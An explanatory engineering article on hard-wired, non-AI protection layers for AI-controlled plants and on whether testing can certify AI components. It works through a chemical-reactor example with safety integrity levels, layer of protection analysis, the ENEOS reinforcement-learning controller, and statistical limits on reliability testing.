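# Non-AI protection layers for AI-controlled systems, and whether AI can certify AI

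## What a non-AI protection layer is

A non-AI protection layer is a safeguard, built without learned components, that prevents harm whatever an AI component does. An AI component is one whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules its designers wrote. Engineers add such layers to plants, vehicles and machines when a controller could hurt people and nobody can fully check what it will do. The practice is older than AI. Nuclear power stations have separate systems that shut the reactor down, and railway signals go to "stop" when the equipment detects specified faults.

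Suppose an AI component controls a chemical reactor, a closed steel vessel in which the reaction gives off heat. Every few seconds it adjusts the flow of cooling water and the feed of raw material to get the most product for the least energy. A bad enough mistake would overheat the contents and raise the pressure until the vessel burst. The plant therefore has a trip, a device that shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a set limit. A pressure switch on the vessel opens at, say, 10 bar, well below the pressure the steel can withstand. This cuts the current to a relay, which releases a spring-loaded valve that closes the feed. The trip contains no software, and the AI component has no way to send it commands.

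Real reactors have had protection of this sort for decades. Margetts (1987) described a batch reactor protected against overpressure by an instrumented trip and a bursting disc, a membrane that gives way when the pressure gets too high. The trip ran on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. Margetts held that a programmable trip in a high-risk application had to be at least as safe as a non-programmable one, and that hard-wired logic might sometimes be the solution. Software was new and distrusted in this role then, but it now counts as the conventional option, and a non-AI protection layer may well contain some.

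The vocabulary here comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from harm. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies the standard's definitions to AI. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the hot contents under pressure. A safe state is one in which the hazard cannot cause harm, such as stopped, depressurised or, for an aircraft, landed. A safety function is what a safeguard does to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event. "Close the feed above 10 bar" is a safety function, but "keep the reactor safe" is too vague to be one.

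Closing the feed is enough to reach a safe state if the reaction dies down without new raw material. Some reactions continue with what is already in the vessel, so the layer has to do more. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, separates passive protective actions, such as isolating the plant or removing power, from active ones, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction or starting emergency cooling. Active protection needs working pumps and a supply of power or water during the emergency, and HSE counts everything the safety function depends on, including utilities, as part of the safety-related system. The reactor's trip therefore includes the switch, wiring, relay and valve, and a stuck valve can make it fail even if the relay works.

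A protection layer can contain no AI and still not be independent. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even after the event that caused the danger has occurred or any other safeguard has failed. If the trip used the same pressure sensor as the AI controller, a blocked sensor would make the controller raise the pressure and prevent the trip from detecting the rise. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more supposedly separate parts fail together.

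### Demands and safety integrity levels

Most of the time the trip does not have to act. An occasion when it does is called a demand. The trip's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when it is needed, and its risk reduction factor is one divided by that probability. A trip that fails on one demand in 200 has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 and a risk reduction factor of 200.

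Idle equipment can break without anyone noticing. A relay contact that welds shut, for example, can go undetected until the next test or emergency. Engineers therefore use a figure averaged over time, which depends on how often somebody tests the trip. The testing company Intertek compares such a function to a household smoke alarm, which senses all year round, may never have to sound, and has a button for a monthly test.

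IEC 61508 sorts safety functions by reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the standard's ranges, which depend on how often the function has to act. A low-demand function has to act at most once a year, a high-demand function has to act more often than that, and a continuous-demand function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. For high and continuous demand, the standard uses the frequency of dangerous failures per hour, because a probability of failure per demand makes little sense for a function that operates nearly all the time.

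| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip that fails once in 200 demands falls in the SIL 2 range. The level a reactor needs depends on how often demands arise and how bad the accident would be.

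A SIL describes a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Suppliers also quote SILs for single devices, but HSE warns that such a figure does not remove the need to confirm the level for the complete function. The numbers in the table describe only part of what a SIL requires. Hardware wears out at random, and statistics on past failures can predict that fairly well. But a mistake in the design or software causes what the standard calls a systematic failure, which recurs every time the same circumstances do until someone changes the design. Each SIL therefore also comes with rules on how people specify, build, check and modify the function. Most errors of an AI component are systematic, since new hardware running the same trained model will repeat them.

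How often an AI controller triggers the trip can determine which side of the line at one demand a year the trip falls on. If the AI component pushes the reactor past 10 bar once in ten years, the trip works in low demand. If it does so every month, the same trip is in high demand, and the engineers have to judge it by a different column. HSE says that failures of any control system that is not itself safety-related can raise the demand rate, so designers should take those failures into account and keep the control system separate from the protection.

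### Three ways AI meets a safety function

ISO/IEC cover three situations in TR 5469, and the reactor can illustrate each.

AI can be part of the safety function. A neural network might monitor dozens of temperatures and flows, recognise the start of a runaway reaction earlier than any pressure switch could, and close the feed itself. Safety engineers traditionally argue that a system behaves in a fixed, specified way and that this behaviour is safe. But IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, notes that AI developers use very different methods from those that conventional safety standards recommend. The developers therefore need some other safety argument. According to ISO/IEC, some international standards forbid AI in this role.

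A non-AI protection layer is a safety function that uses no AI and guards equipment that AI controls. An example is a hard-wired trip on an AI-controlled reactor.

Finally, AI can help design a safety function and then play no part in running it. For example, an engineer might use an AI tool to draft the trip logic. Any error the tool made may still be in the logic when the plant starts up.

ISO/IEC also give an example of a finer scale, which uses letters to show how close the AI comes to the safety function. Level A is for AI within a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that people use only while developing one. Each splits in two, according to whether the AI can make automated decisions or only supports them, for instance by diagnosing faults. At level C the AI is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D it has no effect on the safety function,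 because it is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. The reactor's AI component fits level C, even though none of its commands can reach the trip. ISO/IEC's example for level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, and a controller that can drive the pressure up does that. It would do so even with no wiring between the controller and the trip, because they share the vessel.

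A plant in Japan has run on this pattern for years. Yokogawa (2023), a maker of industrial control systems, announced with the chemical company ENEOS Materials that a reinforcement-learning controller would permanently control a distillation column. Such a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In its first test, in January and February 2022, it ran the column for 35 days without a break. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had previously adjusted two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes. The engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then had operators review its recommendations and enter them by hand for six months before letting it act directly. Rule-based limits constrain its commands, the plant's earlier alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off. "The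 AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. In an interview, Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi said existing interlocks and other safety functions had helped reassure the operators.

The controller has worked for more than four years without problems that ENEOS Materials traces to the model. That figure comes from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and the coverage gives no count of how often an interlock had to act. The record is decent evidence that the AI component is steady but hardly any evidence about the interlocks, which would have been tested little if they seldom had to act.

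The ENEOS arrangement has two kinds of safeguard, the limits on the AI component's commands and the older interlocks, which are easy to confuse. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries, distinguishes them. It covers seven AI projects for industrial plants, including one by Yokogawa and JSR, the company whose synthetic-rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Its diagrams show an "external safety mechanism" that checks the output of the machine-learning part and can overwrite it. They also show, separately and with their own input, safety systems that are independent of the machine learning, such as interlocks, alarms and shutdown. A limit on commands protects against a command that is plainly out of range, but not against a series of reasonable-looking commands that add up to a dangerous pressure. A trip on the pressure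 itself protects against that.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) addresses how good the AI component must be, given a sound trip, by separating two aims that engineers often merge. "Safe AI" means showing that the AI component itself will not cause harm, while "safe use of AI" means arranging the whole system so that no harm follows even when the AI component is wrong.

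Winther and Fredriksen argue against starting with the first aim partly because it limits what the AI can do. Safety-critical AI is safety-critical software and needs the same level of assurance. They think testing from the outside cannot provide that much assurance, so developers have to choose a more tractable kind of AI, restrict what it learns or filter what it does. Each of these gives up some of the ability that made AI attractive. They would first ask whether safety has to depend on the AI at all. Often it does not, because people mostly want AI for other reasons, such as better yield, comfort or fuel savings.

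Winther and Fredriksen illustrate this with a car, though they call the example somewhat simplified. Adaptive cruise control can use AI freely because a separate collision-avoidance function handles safety. Collision avoidance could use radar or laser ranging with simple rules, and lane keeping could follow a cable under the road surface. The cable would make the car's task easier, but every kilometre of road would need one. The principle works better in a chemical plant, where the dangerous quantity is often a pressure or temperature that a cheap instrument can measure.

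In a short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for the same distinction more strongly. They observe that builders tend to rely more on making the AI trustworthy as AI makes up more of the system, and they think this is the wrong way round. Engineers can assure conventional software because they know exactly how it works. They do not know this about an AI component, so they should treat it as an untrusted black box and check or guard it from outside while it runs.

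If the reactor's AI component makes a mistake and the pressure rises to 10 bar, the trip closes the feed and the reaction dies down. The company loses a batch and some hours of production, but nobody is hurt. The error reduces availability, the share of time in which the plant can operate. Winther and Fredriksen therefore describe the AI's faults in such a system as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Reliability usually requires much less rigorous proof than safety.

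The relief applies only if the trip covers the hazard in question. A pressure switch doesn't help if the AI component's mistake produces a toxic by-product at normal pressure. Adding the AI component must also not disturb the trip, for example through a shared sensor or a network connection that lets software change the set point. Winther and Fredriksen accept that the engineers must demonstrate this. Even a trip that meets these conditions can fail. If it fails on one demand in 200, an AI component that causes ten times as many demands will, other things being equal, cause ten times as many accidents.

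A plant that keeps shutting down is of little use, so Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping the old control system, which is simpler and well understood, as a fall-back controller. A monitor watches the state of the process and switches control from the AI component to the fall-back well before the pressure reaches the trip point. Here the monitor only protects production, because the trip still protects people. In a system with no separate trip, the monitor and the fall-back have to keep people safe by themselves. This is runtime assurance in the full sense, which means keeping a system safe in operation with a trusted monitor and fall-back, without first proving the main controller safe. Winther and Fredriksen consider it workable in many cases, depending mainly on whether the process changes slowly enough for the switch to happen in time, but they prefer to have the trip.

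### Two disputed claims

Some engineers go further and conclude that a safety-critical application needs a protection layer that does not rely on AI. This conclusion often comes with a second claim, that one AI system cannot certify another. Certifying a system here means giving the evidence or judgement on which it is accepted as safe enough for use. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone could trust an AI system's verdict on the reactor's controller and still want the hard-wired trip, or could distrust all such verdicts and still allow AI inside a safeguard that people had examined by other means.

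Both are in dispute, and not only between enthusiasts and sceptics. Winther and Fredriksen accept that AI may be the only realistic option for some tasks, such as autonomous driving. Bloomfield and Rushby, who distrust AI components on principle, accept that a guard may itself need AI if it has to perceive its surroundings. They also want research on AI-based checkers, as long as the checkers differ from the systems they check and are demonstrably more reliable.

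## How much protection the application needs, and from what kind of layer

The reactor's trip could be one pressure switch acting on one valve, or several sensors and two valves in series, tested every month. Chemical engineers usually choose between such designs by layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified calculation of how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards already in place. Several chemical companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and a textbook written mainly by William Bridges and Art Dowell spread it through the industry from 2001. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) estimate that engineers have probably done several million of these analyses, and complain that many break the method's rules.

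The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

accident frequency = starting frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Each PFD is the probability of failure on demand of one protection layer. Only the starting frequency has a unit, events per year. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event, and much of LOPA consists of rules for checking this independence.

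### From the scenario to the shortfall

A scenario in LOPA pairs one cause with one consequence. Here, the AI component gives the reactor too little cooling water while it keeps feeding in raw material, and the pressure rises until the vessel bursts and kills someone nearby. The scenarios come from an earlier hazard study, in which a team examines the plant for what could go wrong, so LOPA cannot cover a danger that the team missed. Operators who replace an old controller with an AI component should repeat that study, because the AI component may combine valve settings in ways the old controller never did.

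Teams both underestimate and overestimate the consequences of failures. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour ignited, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts beforehand would have predicted a pool of burning petrol inside the retaining wall and dismissed today's safeguards as overkill. They also find that teams overestimate the danger with pressure vessels, assuming a catastrophe as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, although the vessel has passed a water test at 130% or 150% of that setting and should not burst below about three times its maximum working pressure. Some companies therefore analyse a leak and a burst as separate scenarios.

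The next step is to estimate how often the cause occurs. Suppose the AI component starts such an overpressure 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. (This figure and the others in the example are illustrative.) Most companies assume 0.1 a year for a conventional controller, which is close to the lowest rate that IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, allows for an ordinary control system. Engineers who want to assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, have to design the controller to SIL 1. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that works on the standard, calls this limit pessimistic for most control loops. He still defends it, partly because staff can alter a control loop, or leave it in manual, without the formal review that a safety system gets.

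An AI controller does the same job as an ordinary control system, so the same limit should apply to it. Even if a supplier promises one error in a century, the analysis can assume nothing better than one in 11 years. The limit doesn't guarantee that the AI component will perform even that well. Its true error rate could be much higher, and is hard to establish because its errors may depend on situations that nobody has tested.

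The tolerable frequency in the example is 1 in 100,000 a year. Some countries set numerical limits by law, while the United States lets each company choose its own. The number means little until someone states who is at risk and from what. After Buncefield, researchers at HSE's laboratory reviewed 15 analyses of fuel tanks that companies had submitted. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) found that most used a target of one in a million a year for "all risks" and did not make clear what that covered. Whether a target applies to one scenario or to all of them matters, because ten scenarios that each just meet a target of 1 in 100,000 a year can together expose the same worker to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

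The reactor has two safeguards besides the trip. An alarm at 8 bar prompts an operator to close the feed by hand, and the team assumes this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve, which vents the vessel if the pressure goes well past the trip point, fails 1 time in 100. Without the trip, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. That is 20 times the tolerable frequency. The trip therefore needs a risk reduction factor of at least 20, which falls in the SIL 1 range.

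A trip usually guards against several causes. Himakuntala, a controls engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that analysing them one at a time understates what the trip has to achieve. Suppose the cooling pump also fails once in ten years, and the pressure then rises too fast for the operator to act. Only the relief valve can then be counted as protection, so without the trip this cause alone would burst the vessel 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year. The trip would have to reduce that rate by a factor of 100. Both causes together require a factor of 120, which moves the trip from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The figures below leave the pump out again so that the effect of the AI component is easier to see.

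### What a safeguard must do to earn credit

*A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) lists the four tests that IEC 61511 sets for a protection layer. The layer must be specific, meaning it is designed to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event. It must be independent of the event's cause and of every other layer the team counts. It must be dependable, so its design has to deal with both systematic and random faults. It must also be auditable, so that staff can check regularly that it still works. Kenexis adds security against tampering and a formal procedure for later changes.

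Himakuntala applies tests like these to an amine stripping column, a tower in which heat drives gases such as toxic hydrogen sulphide out of a liquid. Several of the protections the column had on paper did not count. The plant had raised the feed rate by half, and nobody on the review team knew whether the relief valve was still big enough, so the team gave it no credit. A spare pump started automatically and had its own controller and power supply, but nobody tested it. Operators ran the temperature control manually a quarter of the time. The company counted an operator's response to an alarm only if the operator had 30 minutes to act, and the pressure could reach the relief valve's setting in 15.

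The relief valve on the AI-controlled reactor could lose its credit in the same way. If a higher feed rate gives more product, the AI component may learn to raise it, moving the reactor into conditions for which nobody sized the valve. The engineers would have to limit the feed rate by other means or size the valve for the feed pump's maximum flow.

The credit a layer gets also has to account for everything it needs in order to work. Many relief valves have isolating valves on either side, which staff close for maintenance. Bridges and colleagues report data from several companies in which relief valves had a probability of failure of 0.001 to 0.02. The chance that somebody had left an isolating valve shut was higher, at 0.01 to 0.04, even though a tag marked it as one to keep open. The committee behind a 2015 guideline book therefore decided that such a relief valve should count as failing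 1 time in 10. A site can claim a better figure if an independent audit shows an error rate below 0.005, or if it installs hardware that keeps a path open. If the reactor's relief valve has ordinary isolating valves, the trip needs a factor of 200 instead of 20.

### How far the control system counts

In many plants the ordinary control system both runs the process and sounds the alarms. Under IEC 61511, engineers may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protection layer in such a system. They may count at most two such layers in one scenario, or one if the control system's own failure is the cause.

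Kenexis illustrates the limit with a fired heater, a furnace in which liquid flows through hot tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Suppose a faulty control loop cuts the flow, an alarm warns of hot tubes, and an automatic function turns the flame down. If one control system does all three, that is one more than the limit allows. The flame function would probably fail the independence test anyway, because it would use the same flow sensor as the faulty loop.

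Practitioners disagree about how much two such layers may share. Marszal accepts a common processor as long as the sensors, input and output cards and valves are separate. This position rests on fault trees, diagrams that trace which combinations of failures cause an accident. They show that two layers with a common processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but not 1,000. Bridges and colleagues want separate processors too. Himakuntala allowed the stripping column only one layer in its control system, although the system had redundant processors. A standby processor helps less than it seems to, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed. It would help even less against an AI component's errors, because a standby running the same model would repeat them.

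The AI component causes the reactor's overpressure, so the control system already appears once in the scenario. It can appear a second time, as the operator's alarm, if the alarm has its own sensor. If the alarm shares the AI component's pressure sensor, the team should give it no credit as a protection layer, because a failure of that sensor could affect both.

| Case | Overpressures a year | Alarm fails | Relief valve fails | Bursts a year without the trip | Factor the trip needs | SIL |
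|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 20 | 1 |
| AI component causes ten times as many | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 200 | 2 |
| Relief valve has ordinary isolating valves | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 200 | 2 |
| Alarm shares the AI component's sensor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 200 | 2 |
| Isolating valves and shared sensor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 3 |

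### When demands become frequent

The SIL ranges for low demand apply only up to one demand a year, so they don't cover the alarm if an AI component starts two overpressures a year. The trip faces a demand only when the alarm fails, which is 0.2 times a year if operators stop nine overpressures in ten. Himakuntala would let an alarm reduce the demand on a trip only if the plant manages and monitors the alarm well. Otherwise the trip faces two demands a year, and the engineers have to judge it by its dangerous failures per hour.

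Bridges and colleagues instead treat the first layer to act as being in high demand if demands come more than twice as often as tests. For example, a layer might have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, an annual test and 10 demands a year. Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate, as is usual, gives 0.1 events let through each year. But the 0.01 is an average over a year in which a broken layer would stay broken until the next test. It comes from the formula PFD = λT/2, where λ is the rate at which the layer breaks and T is the time between tests, so λ = 2 × 0.01 / 1 year = 0.02 a year. Because demands come every few weeks, one soon follows each breakage and reveals it. The layer therefore lets through about one event per breakage, or about 0.02 a year, which is a fifth of the first estimate.

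This correction makes frequent demands look less dangerous, but it applies only to equipment that breaks and stays broken. It doesn't apply to an operator, who can overlook any one alarm, so ten times as many alarms still mean ten times as many misses. It also doesn't apply to a relief valve that is too small for the event, because that valve fails every time.

### Choosing the kind of layer

Many kinds of equipment can reduce risk by a factor of 20, and sometimes a change to the process makes that reduction unnecessary. Bridges and colleagues object that companies often ask which SIL a trip needs before asking whether the risk is already tolerable or whether something better than a trip would reduce it. Unnecessary trips cost money to maintain and shut the plant down for no reason, and restarting it carries its own risk of accidents.

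Safety engineers commonly rank the options in a five-step hierarchy of controls. They prefer to eliminate the hazard, then substitute something less dangerous, then add engineered safeguards, then rely on procedures, and only as a last resort give people protective equipment. The reactor's owners could build a vessel strong enough for any pressure the reaction can produce, or choose a milder reaction. They could also fit a mechanical stop to the cooling valve so that the AI component can never close it completely. The stop and the trip are engineered safeguards, while the operator's alarm depends on a procedure.

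Engineered safeguards for AI differ in how closely they match the danger. On a fixed-wing drone, a few lines of conventional code can refuse any command that would tilt the wing to its stall angle, where it loses lift. A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency can use a fixed list of trigger words to send anyone who types "chest pain" straight to a nurse, but the list misses patients who describe the pain in other words. If an AI component recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a fixed maximum prevents an overdose but not a dose that is too small.

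For this reason the hierarchy is only a rough guide. It sorts measures by type, whereas LOPA gives credit based on evidence about the particular device. The hierarchy ranks a relief valve with ordinary isolating valves above an alarm that depends on an operator, yet LOPA counts both as failing 1 time in 10.

### Adding AI to a plant with or without a trip

The protection needed also depends heavily on what the plant already has. Winther and Fredriksen compare two upgrades in which a monitor can switch control from the AI component to the old controller, which is kept as a fall-back. In one, the plant has an independent safety function, such as the reactor's trip, while in the other, only the old control logic has kept the process safe.

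In the plant with a trip, the safety argument needs only one new claim, that neither the AI component nor the monitor can interfere with the trip. The argument does not depend on how the AI component works inside, so the component could even keep learning while it runs the plant. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the plant will be as safe as before.

That conclusion holds only if the trip has to act no more often than before. Suppose the old controller caused 0.2 overpressures a year and the AI component on its own would cause 2. The monitor and the fall-back then have to prevent nine out of ten. Winther and Fredriksen describe the monitor and fall-back as a way to keep the plant running reliably, but the safety calculation now relies on them to cut overpressures by a factor of 10, so they have to meet the criteria for a protection layer. A factor of 10 is also the most they can be credited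 with as part of an ordinary control system. If that system also sounds the operator's alarm, it is counted three times in one scenario, through the AI component, the monitor and the alarm, and the team has to drop the credit for the monitor or the alarm.

The plant without a trip needs a more demanding argument. According to Winther and Fredriksen, its engineers have to show that:

- the monitor detects when the process leaves its defined bounds, and hands over control before the process becomes unsafe;
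- the old controller can keep the process safe from that point on;
- neither the AI component nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

They consider the last claim familiar work in functional safety, and think existing control theory can support the other two. But under LOPA, the reactor still needs a risk reduction factor of 20 with the alarm and the relief valve in place, twice what an ordinary control system may claim. The owners would have to show that the monitor and the old controller meet SIL 1, or install a trip after all. For a reactor, where a pressure switch is enough, the trip will probably be cheaper. An aircraft has no equivalent of closing the feed, so its designers may have to make the harder argument.

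### How the analysis goes wrong

In the worked example, a team would be wrong to credit the AI component as a safeguard on the grounds that it constantly watches the pressure and will cut the feed if it rises, because the component caused the rise. If a failed pump had caused it, the limit for ordinary control systems would allow a factor of up to 10, but the AI component would still have to pass the four tests. Dependability would be the obstacle. Somebody would have to show that the component's training had dealt with systematic faults, so a cautious team would give it no credit.

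Designers of conventional plants have made the same mistake in hardware. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a unit that recovers petrol vapour at fuel terminals. Its overfill protection and emergency shutdown both ran in the ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open, and the protection failed too. Petrol flowed through the unit and out of the air stack, with a risk of fire and explosion.

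Double counting is easy to miss on a worksheet. One of the 15 fuel-tank studies listed failure of the automatic tank gauge as a cause of overfilling, then counted the gauge's own alarm as protection. In another fuel-storage case, one operator read the tank level and a second confirmed it by dipping the tank. The analysts assumed that each would err 1 time in 1,000 and multiplied the figures to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would err. Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other, so the second check may add little. In a 2026 conference poster, the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, where Bridges and Dowell work, states that most companies still count the control system too many times, which gives a "false sense of independence".

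Other errors come from the numbers used. The most common fault that Chambers and colleagues found was copying values from the standard's tables without showing that they suited the site. Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on an assumption. The total frequency of starting events ranged from about 0.0002 to nearly 12 a year for broadly similar work. Sites fill their tanks at different rates, and the studies did not all count the same starting events, but real differences can hardly explain a 50,000-fold range. Chambers and Pearson mention an engineer who used error probabilities from the company's records without knowing where they came from, and remembered only that the company had always used them. An AI component has no long operating record, so a team may be tempted to borrow the 0.1 a year that companies assume for conventional controllers.

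Suppose a reactor runs eight-hour batches, and a loss of cooling can cause a runaway reaction only during two hours of each batch. Bridges and colleagues accept dividing the starting frequency by four only if staff confirm that the cooling works before each critical period. Otherwise, the cooling may fail earlier without anyone noticing, and the reaction then runs away as soon as the critical period begins.

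Even a careful analysis gives only a rough answer. Bridges and colleagues put the uncertainty of a typical input at a factor of 10 either way, and consider any calculated frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year meaningless. They cite nuclear power, where operators calculated that a reactor would have a core meltdown about once in a million years. They count eight meltdowns worldwide in about 9,000 reactor-years. They say three of these were never made public, but the other five alone give a rate more than 500 times the one calculated.

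They think no one can calculate a figure as low as the reactor's target of 1 in 100,000. They advise engineers to distrust the absolute numbers but trust comparisons between designs. A team that calculates that it needs a factor of 20 should therefore not buy a trip that only just achieves 20. A SIL 2 trip with a factor of 200 would meet the target in every row of the table except the last, and the owners can rule that row out by giving the alarm its own sensor.

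## What testing and analysis can show about the AI itself

The reactor's owners could do without the trip if they could show that the AI component is safe enough. Their target is at most one burst in 100,000 years. With the alarm and the relief valve still in place, the AI could start an overpressure at most 0.01 times a year, or once a century. With no other protection, it could make at most one such error in 100,000 years, or roughly one in a billion hours.

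Aircraft makers face almost the same number. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the combined service life of all aircraft of one type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) translates this into a critical failure rate no worse than one in a billion hours.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose the AI component makes dangerous errors at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If T hours pass without a dangerous error, the engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

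error rate ≤ 3 / T

because a component with a higher rate would have passed the test less than 1 time in 20. Showing one error in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years.

| Protection besides the AI component | Dangerous errors it may make | Failure-free running needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
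| Trip, alarm and relief valve (as in the worked example) | 0.2 a year | 15 years |
| Alarm and relief valve | 0.01 a year | 300 years |
| None | 0.00001 a year | 300,000 years |

The calculation can treat the errors as random even though the same trained model repeats its mistakes. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either right or wrong for any given input, but inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures look random from outside. For an aircraft system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, they calculated that a single test unit would run for about 10 billion hours before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the wait would be 114 years.

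Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit with a different argument. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about a program and watches it work for t hours, they should put the chance that it works for another s hours at t / (t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, that gives a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 1% chance of another 99,000.

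The first row of the table is achievable, since a company with 15 identical reactors could collect the 15 years in one. Taken at face value, four trouble-free years of the ENEOS controller put the upper limit at 0.75 dangerous errors a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to establish that.

Testing is much more powerful when a function rarely has to act and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli give the expected time to find one failure at aircraft levels of reliability, if each test takes a tenth of a second. It is 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. They set the second case aside because flight control programs cannot run that slowly, but a trip rarely has to act. If a neural network took over the reactor's trip and had to provide a risk reduction factor of 20,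 it would have to stop 60 overpressures in a row in testing (3 divided by 0.05). A factor of 2,000 would require 6,000, which a fast simulator might run in a day.

The simulated overpressures would have to resemble real ones, though, both in their types and in how often each type occurs. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that even the most detailed simulators simplify reality, and that engineers know little about how small differences in data affect a trained model. Testers also need a way to tell whether each answer was right. For the reactor, they can check the simulated pressure, but for a network that looks for people in camera images, a person usually has to label every test image.

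Safety engineers sometimes accept a long failure-free record, called "proven in use", in place of other evidence. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, put the minimum at 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the 3/T rule, 3 million hours show at most one failure per million hours, which is the strict end of the SIL 1 range, and 300 million hours show at most one per 100 million, which is the lenient end of the SIL 4 range. A single plant would have to run for 340 years to reach even 3 million hours, and Braband and Schäbe say that such hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

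### Updates and new surroundings

A developer who finds an error during the test will want to fix it and carry on. For conventional software, statisticians have models that estimate how reliability grows as programmers remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time increased almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The frequent faults show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

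These models mostly assume that each fix works and does no harm. Littlewood and Strigini reject that assumption for safety-critical software because a bad fix could make the program worse by any amount. The only remedy they see is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure, so the count of failure-free hours largely starts again.

This problem is worse for an AI component. A programmer can often show which functions a one-line change affects, but retraining changes a model's behaviour across all its inputs, including those it handled correctly before. According to NCC Group, even the order of the training examples can make a significant difference, so after any change to the data or the training process, the developers will probably have to revalidate the whole model.

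The hours are also evidence about only one operating environment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same computer operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's reliability figure into another's. At the reactor, a new supplier's raw material might react faster, or deposits in the cooling pipes might weaken the effect of opening the valve. The AI component's code would be unchanged, but its record would come from a plant that behaved differently. The trip at 10 bar would also need checking, but only for whether 10 bar still leaves enough time.

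### What conventional software has besides tests

Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers know how an airliner's software works, so they can give reasons for each claim about it. Testing then confirms a belief that already has other support, which is why nobody tests the computers for 340,000 years.

A programmable version of the reactor's trip shows where that support comes from. The specification requires the trip to close the feed above 10 bar. An engineer can point to the instruction that compares the reading with 10, and a colleague can review it. Testers can concentrate on 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 bar, because they can see no reason in the code to expect anything odd at 7. If they find a fault, a programmer can fix it and trace what else the change affects.

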